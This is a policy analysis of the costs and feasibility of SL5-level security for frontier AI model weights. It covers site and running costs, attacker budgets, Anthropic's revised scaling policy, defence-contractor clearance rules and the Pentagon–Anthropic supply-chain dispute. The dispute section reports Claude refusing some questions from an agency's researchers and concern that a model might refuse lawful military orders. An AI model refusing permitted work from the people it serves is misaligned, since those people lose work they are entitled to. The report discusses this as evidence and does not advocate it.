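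Nevo gives no breakdown, so it isn't clear whether the sum includes the chips. At Abilene's estimated cost, $30 billion would pay for nearly five buildings. Much of the money would buy computing capacity that developers need anyway, so the cost of security is the difference between an SL5 site and an ordinary one with the same chips. If SL5 added 20 per cent to the cost of an ordinary site, a figure invented for illustration, a $30 billion site would include $5 billion for security, or 0.7 per cent of the four companies' spending.

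An existing secure site suggests that most of the cost comes from the scale of AI computing. The engineering company Jacobs helped deliver a $1.2 billion data facility with 100,000 square feet of data centre space and more than 1.3 million square feet of support and office space, according to its *Delivering secure, resilient national‑scale data infrastructure*. The facility isn't an SL5 site, and AI chips need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers, but a small pilot might well cost nearer to one billion dollars than to tens of billions.

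### Running costs and lost research

Few figures exist for the cost of running an SL5 site. Nevo wants public-private partnerships to operate the sites, as they operate the Energy Department's national laboratories, but gives no annual budget.

Staff would probably be a small part of the cost. To use invented figures, paying 80 people with access to the weights $500,000 each would cost $40 million a year, and 100 escorts at $200,000 each would add $20 million. Idle chips could cost much more. A $30 billion site that lasted five years would cost $6 billion a year, so leaving its machines idle 5 per cent of the time while researchers waited for code reviews would waste $300 million a year, five times the wage bill. On these figures, a developer should probably worry more about delays than about salaries.

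The Carnegie Endowment paper estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the US more than $500 million over its lifetime, over 5 per cent of its total value. At that rate, three months of inspections would cost more than $125 million in delay unless they were done during construction. The estimate is for a commercial site, and the loss would be different at one that did only internal research.

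Lost research speed is the hardest cost to estimate and could be the largest. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research and SL5 slows the work by 10 per cent, it would lose $2 billion of work a year. Over ten years the loss would be $20 billion, two-thirds of the cost of a $30 billion site. At 30 per cent, it would be $60 billion, twice the cost of the site.

The experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought a developer could limit the rate of outgoing data without much inconvenience, while others expected severe harm to legitimate work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list restrictions on remote work, travel and communication among the measures that might be needed to protect algorithmic ideas from the strongest states. A developer that protected only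 its weights might avoid many of these restrictions.

Ladish's guess of a third of the company's budget is the broadest estimate. For a company spending $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion. But some of the largest costs, such as designing security features into a chip, don't grow with the company's budget. AI companies' budgets have grown greatly since he spoke in early 2024, so the share today is probably smaller than he guessed.

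### What an attacker's billion buys

The Task Force assumes that an attacker can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. That sum isn't directly comparable with the cost of a $30 billion site, mainly because the two cover different things, so it doesn't follow that the defenders would outspend the attacker thirty to one.

The attacker's $1 billion comes on top of equipment, access and skills that the state has built up over decades. RAND notes that one more attack costs far less than developing the capability. It gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that used the flaw in ten operations would spend $50,000 per operation.

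Few states could afford a $1 billion operation. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, less than the cost of this one operation. It also cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. Spread over three years, $1 billion would take up about 9 per cent of that operations budget each year. The $1 billion is the upper limit of a category of operations, not an estimate of what stealing a particular model's weights would cost.

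The defenders' money would protect every model stored at the site for years, against criminals and less capable states as well as a top-tier one, and the site would do useful computing the whole time. The attacker has to steal only one model and can do so through a single weakness.

Spending heavily on an asset doesn't by itself protect it. Ladish says the US spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter alone, and China still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using their access to reach others. An SL5 site would also depend on chip makers, builders and cloud partners, so some of the security budget would have to go to protecting those companies.

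It is more useful to compare the extra money a developer spends on security with the extra cost to an attacker of each successful theft. If 80 to 90 per cent of attempts failed and each cost $1 billion, a state that could keep trying would spend $5 billion to $10 billion on average for one success. If it could reuse enough between attempts to cut the cost of each to $100 million, the average would be $500 million to $1 billion. A failed attempt might also alert the developer and make the next one harder, which is a good reason to spend part of the security budget on detection.

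## Whether a private company can operate this way

A developer could raise the money for SL5 and still be unable to work under it, because its researchers can leave, its customers can switch to another supplier, and its rivals can move ahead during the years it spends reaching SL5.

### Staff, shareholders and rivals

Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would move to a remote site or accept the strict compartments of classified programmes. The objection about location is easier to answer, because secret work doesn't require a remote site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is about 45 miles from San Francisco. A suburban site has drawbacks, though, and by 2012 the government had moved the laboratory's larger stocks of plutonium elsewhere, partly because they were expensive to guard.

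Commercial developers already use a mild form of compartmentalization. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to sort staff into several clearance levels, divide access by type of asset, and give researchers tools that never expose the weights. It said that many of its planned controls were already in place. These compartments keep researchers away from the weights file, which most of them don't need. Thiergart objects to compartments that would keep researchers from each other's ideas. Those would do far more damage, because one team may need another's discovery.

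Shareholders are a newer constraint. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*. A $30 billion SL5 site would cost less than half of that, but shareholders expect sales to grow, and a company would have to justify the revenue it lost by keeping its best model sealed. Secrecy is also harder for a listed company. US rules generally require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons.

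Any research time a developer loses to security helps its rivals. If security slows its research by 10 per cent, the developer does 21.6 months of work in two years and finishes 2.4 months behind a rival that started level. At 30 per cent, it finishes 7.2 months behind. A government can pay for walls and guards, and could offer extra chips or cheap power to make up some of the lost time. Otherwise, the developer keeps its position only if its rivals slow down too or if it started with a lead large enough to absorb the delay.

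### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's retreat from its own security promises is the best-documented case of these pressures. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promised that if a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply matching safeguards. Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, but the US government moved slowly. The thresholds were also hard to apply. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high.

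In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table combines the company's account with a comparison by GovAI.

| Subject | What Anthropic had promised | What it now does alone | What it recommends to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | ASL-3 security, then a standard equivalent to RAND's SL4 for more capable models | Keeps ASL-3 security | SL4 for more capable models |
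| Pausing | Implied that it would stop training and deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards | Makes no promise to pause, but remains free to | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely |
| Automated AI research | A documented case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursues the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not binding | The same "strong argument" |

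Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

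Anthropic cited SL5 to illustrate how demanding its higher levels might become. It gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a company could hardly meet alone. The SL5 example supports the third reason only in part, because Anthropic moved SL4, not SL5, from a promise to a recommendation. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, and Thiergart doesn't think it requires a joint effort with government. The burden of getting ahead of competitors on security explains the SL4 decision better than doubts about feasibility do.

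GovAI largely accepts that cost as a real problem and prefers an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it argues that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation.

Version 3.0 is therefore good evidence that a developer won't pay for strong security without help, but weak evidence about what it could do with help. An earlier revision, made in May 2025 when Anthropic activated ASL-3, changed a footnote so that the standard excluded threats from all insiders working for a state, rather than only highly sophisticated ones. SL5 has to stop all of these insiders, whether or not they are sophisticated.

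One clause in the new policy could help SL5 spread. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. If a government helped one developer reach SL5 cheaply, Anthropic would have a reason to follow, provided the first developer disclosed enough about its security to count as strong evidence.

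### Contractors with secret and commercial work

Defence contractors show that a company can protect state secrets and still run an ordinary business. Boeing, for example, builds airliners as well as classified military aircraft. A contractor can do this on its own premises if it has a facility clearance, which it gets in four steps:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company because a contract requires access to classified material.
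2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the company's ownership. The company's top executive and its security officers must also get personal clearances.
3. The company signs an agreement to follow federal security rules, and inspectors visit periodically.
4. Cleared staff do the secret work in approved areas, while other staff continue the commercial work elsewhere.

Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company. The company must report any foreign holder of 5 per cent or more of its shares, and the remedy depends on how much power the holder has over it.

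| Foreign holder's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Can't appoint a director | The board passes a resolution that keeps the holder away from classified work. |
| Has a board seat but not control | A security control agreement adds cleared outside directors and restricts contact. |
| Controls the company | A special security agreement sets stricter limits, and access to the most secret material usually needs further approval. |
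| Controls a company that needs full access | A proxy agreement or voting trust transfers the holder's votes to cleared US citizens. |

The American arm of BAE Systems has a British parent and works under a special security agreement. Frontier developers would probably need some remedies for foreign ownership too, since state-backed funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic and an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI. Small holdings without a board seat are easy to deal with.

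Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The vetting took three times as long as the SL5 Task Force allows for activating SL5. The clearance also doesn't cover Anthropic's own weights, which aren't normally classified.

Boeing's airliners and its secret aircraft are different products, so it can keep the two businesses separate at little cost. A frontier developer sells access to the same weights it has to protect, or to a close derivative of them. The government also reimburses many of a defence contractor's security costs through its contracts, whereas a developer that raised its prices to cover security could lose customers to cheaper rivals.

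### National laboratories and Nevo's facility

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a university, company or consortium employs the staff and manages the work. The contract covers the operator's costs and pays a fee, and the government can choose another operator when the contract ends. Honeywell, for example, runs Sandia National Laboratories through a subsidiary. Foreign scientists work at many of the laboratories, but in areas without classified material.

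A security scare can interrupt research. In 2004 the director of Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, stopped nearly all work there after two classified disks seemed to have gone missing. Parts of the laboratory took months to restart, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

Nevo's full-scale SL5 sites would use a similar arrangement, in which the government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would operate them. But a national laboratory works mainly for the government, while a developer would bring its own commercial product to the site. The laboratories' user facilities are a closer precedent for commercial work. Drug companies, for example, can pay the full cost of confidential experiments at a laboratory's X-ray source and keep the results.

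A developer could rent space at a state-owned SL5 site on similar terms, keeping ownership of its weights while the government guarded the perimeter. But the developer's best model would stay at the site for months or years, while a drug company might need the X-ray source for a few days. If the government ended the arrangement, the developer might have nowhere equally secure to move.

### RAND's four governance models

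Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of getting developers to adopt stronger security. They studied seven existing American compliance schemes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Their ratings of the four approaches are judgements, since nobody has tried any of them at full scale on frontier developers.

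| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress sets rules for high-risk developers, backed by inspections, fines and suspension | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must qualify before agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and publishes which developers pass | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
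| Voluntary collaboration | Developers regulate themselves, and government helps with standards, intelligence, test attacks and vetting | Low | Low | Light |

Voluntary collaboration rates low because it improves security only in particular areas and only at companies that choose to take part. The rating applies to the industry as a whole, so one willing developer could still become much more secure. The rating counts more heavily against the June 2026 offer to "willing" companies, which includes most of the same kinds of help. It has little bearing on Nevo's plan, because none of the four models includes a site that the state builds and owns. Mitch and colleagues thank Nevo for strategic direction, but that doesn't mean he agrees with every rating.

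The high rating for enforced standards also needs qualifying. A legal duty doesn't supply the chips and buildings that SL5 needs, and fines might not change a company's decision. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would then pay at most $1 billion a year. If SL5 cost it $1 billion a year in extra construction and $2 billion in lost research (both invented figures), paying the fine would be cheaper. The power to suspend the company's operations would be a much stronger threat.

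Under the model for federal use, developers would need the equivalent of SL5 before their systems handled Secret or Top Secret data. No developer is known to have reached SL5. If the rule took effect immediately, agencies might have to remove the models that eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put on classified networks. If the government phased it in over several years, developers would have a paying customer for a small SL5 system that only ran finished models.

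The argument for partnership is therefore stronger if the government also requires developers to meet SL5. Its help would make SL5 possible, and the requirement would keep rivals from gaining an advantage by opting out. American law would not apply to developers in other countries, so some competitive pressure would remain.

### The conditions attached to state help

The June 2026 presidential memorandum offers companies security help but threatens the contracts of those that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz assess both the help and the threat in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, a former NSA official, notes that the ban on disabling systems also covers materially modifying them without the government's knowledge and approval.

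The rule against modifying systems could delay urgent security work. A developer that found a planted weakness in a model an agency was using would need approval to replace the model. If the developer changed its encryption keys after a suspected theft, the agency's copy might stop working. The developer and the agency could avoid delay by agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance.

The rule on ending contracts concerns what a model may do, but it could also affect the protection of weights, because the Defense Department buys AI models and is one of the agencies that would provide the security help. Its dispute with Anthropic shows how a disagreement with the department as a customer can spread beyond the original issue.

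### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the contract terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

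In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

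On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

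Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March the Pentagon formally designated it under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| Law | Whose conduct can create the risk | Court's decision | Position in early December 2026 |
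|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An "adversary" | The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. | A permanent injunction blocks the designation. |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) | "Any person" | The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. | The designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. |

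In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had dropped its claim that the company had a secret way into models already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. She also noted that after the designations officials kept negotiating a contract and discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

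The appeals court considered a broader law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some questions from an agency's researchers and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

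The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander can't risk finding out during an operation that a model will refuse an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a related point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one to bar contractors from using Claude in their own defence work.

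Anthropic's position was not unusual among developers. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the Pentagon accepted those terms, its dispute with Anthropic was probably as much about trust and who interprets the limits as about the limits themselves.

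The Pentagon kept using Claude for a time, including in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, but by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

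On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed.

### What the dispute means for protecting weights

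The dispute was not about whether Anthropic could keep its weights safe. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not say the company's models were insecure. The case therefore doesn't show that a private company can't work under government security rules, and the Top Secret clearance suggests that one can.

It does show that a developer takes a political risk when it depends on the state. Suppose Anthropic had kept its best model at a site owned by the Defense Department in February 2026. Neither designation was written for a company storing its own weights, but during the dispute the department would have controlled the guards, the gates and perhaps the keys. Even without such a site, Michael, who calls Anthropic a risk, is also building the government's system for reporting breaches, so the company may have to report a theft to him.

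A separate agency could reduce this danger. The Energy Department already owns laboratories that outside companies use, and it buys far less AI for combat. A contract or law could also guarantee a developer continued access to the site during a dispute with another department over sales. Developers could rely on that guarantee through a change of president only if it came from Congress.

### Which parts of a company could work at SL5

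The people and systems closest to the weights could most easily work at SL5, because few of them need contact with customers or the rest of the company.

| Part of the developer | Could it work at SL5? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Storing finished weights and managing keys | Yes | Vetting the small group with access |
| Large training runs | Probably | Fitting the run into one site and waiting for approved code |
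| Running finished models for staff or government clients | Probably | Limited outgoing data |
| Studying the inside of a sealed model | In part | Researchers often change their programs and need detailed results |
| Developing new algorithms | Only with heavy losses | Ideas spread through conversation, and many researchers are not US citizens |
| Serving the public | Not with the sealed model | Too much outgoing data, so customers would need a derivative |

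A company could put the sealed work in a separate American subsidiary with its own cleared directors, as some foreign-owned defence contractors do. The parent could keep its foreign investors, international staff and public products. But the parent's researchers would still create many of the ideas that make the sealed model valuable, and those ideas would have weaker protection.

How much the company slows down depends on how much of its research has to move inside. If 30 per cent of the work took place there and went 30 per cent more slowly, the whole company would slow by 9 per cent and lose about 2.2 months over two years. This assumes that staff outside never have to wait for results from inside. As sealed models take over more of the research, more of the work will happen inside, so the slowdown will grow when the weights are most worth stealing.
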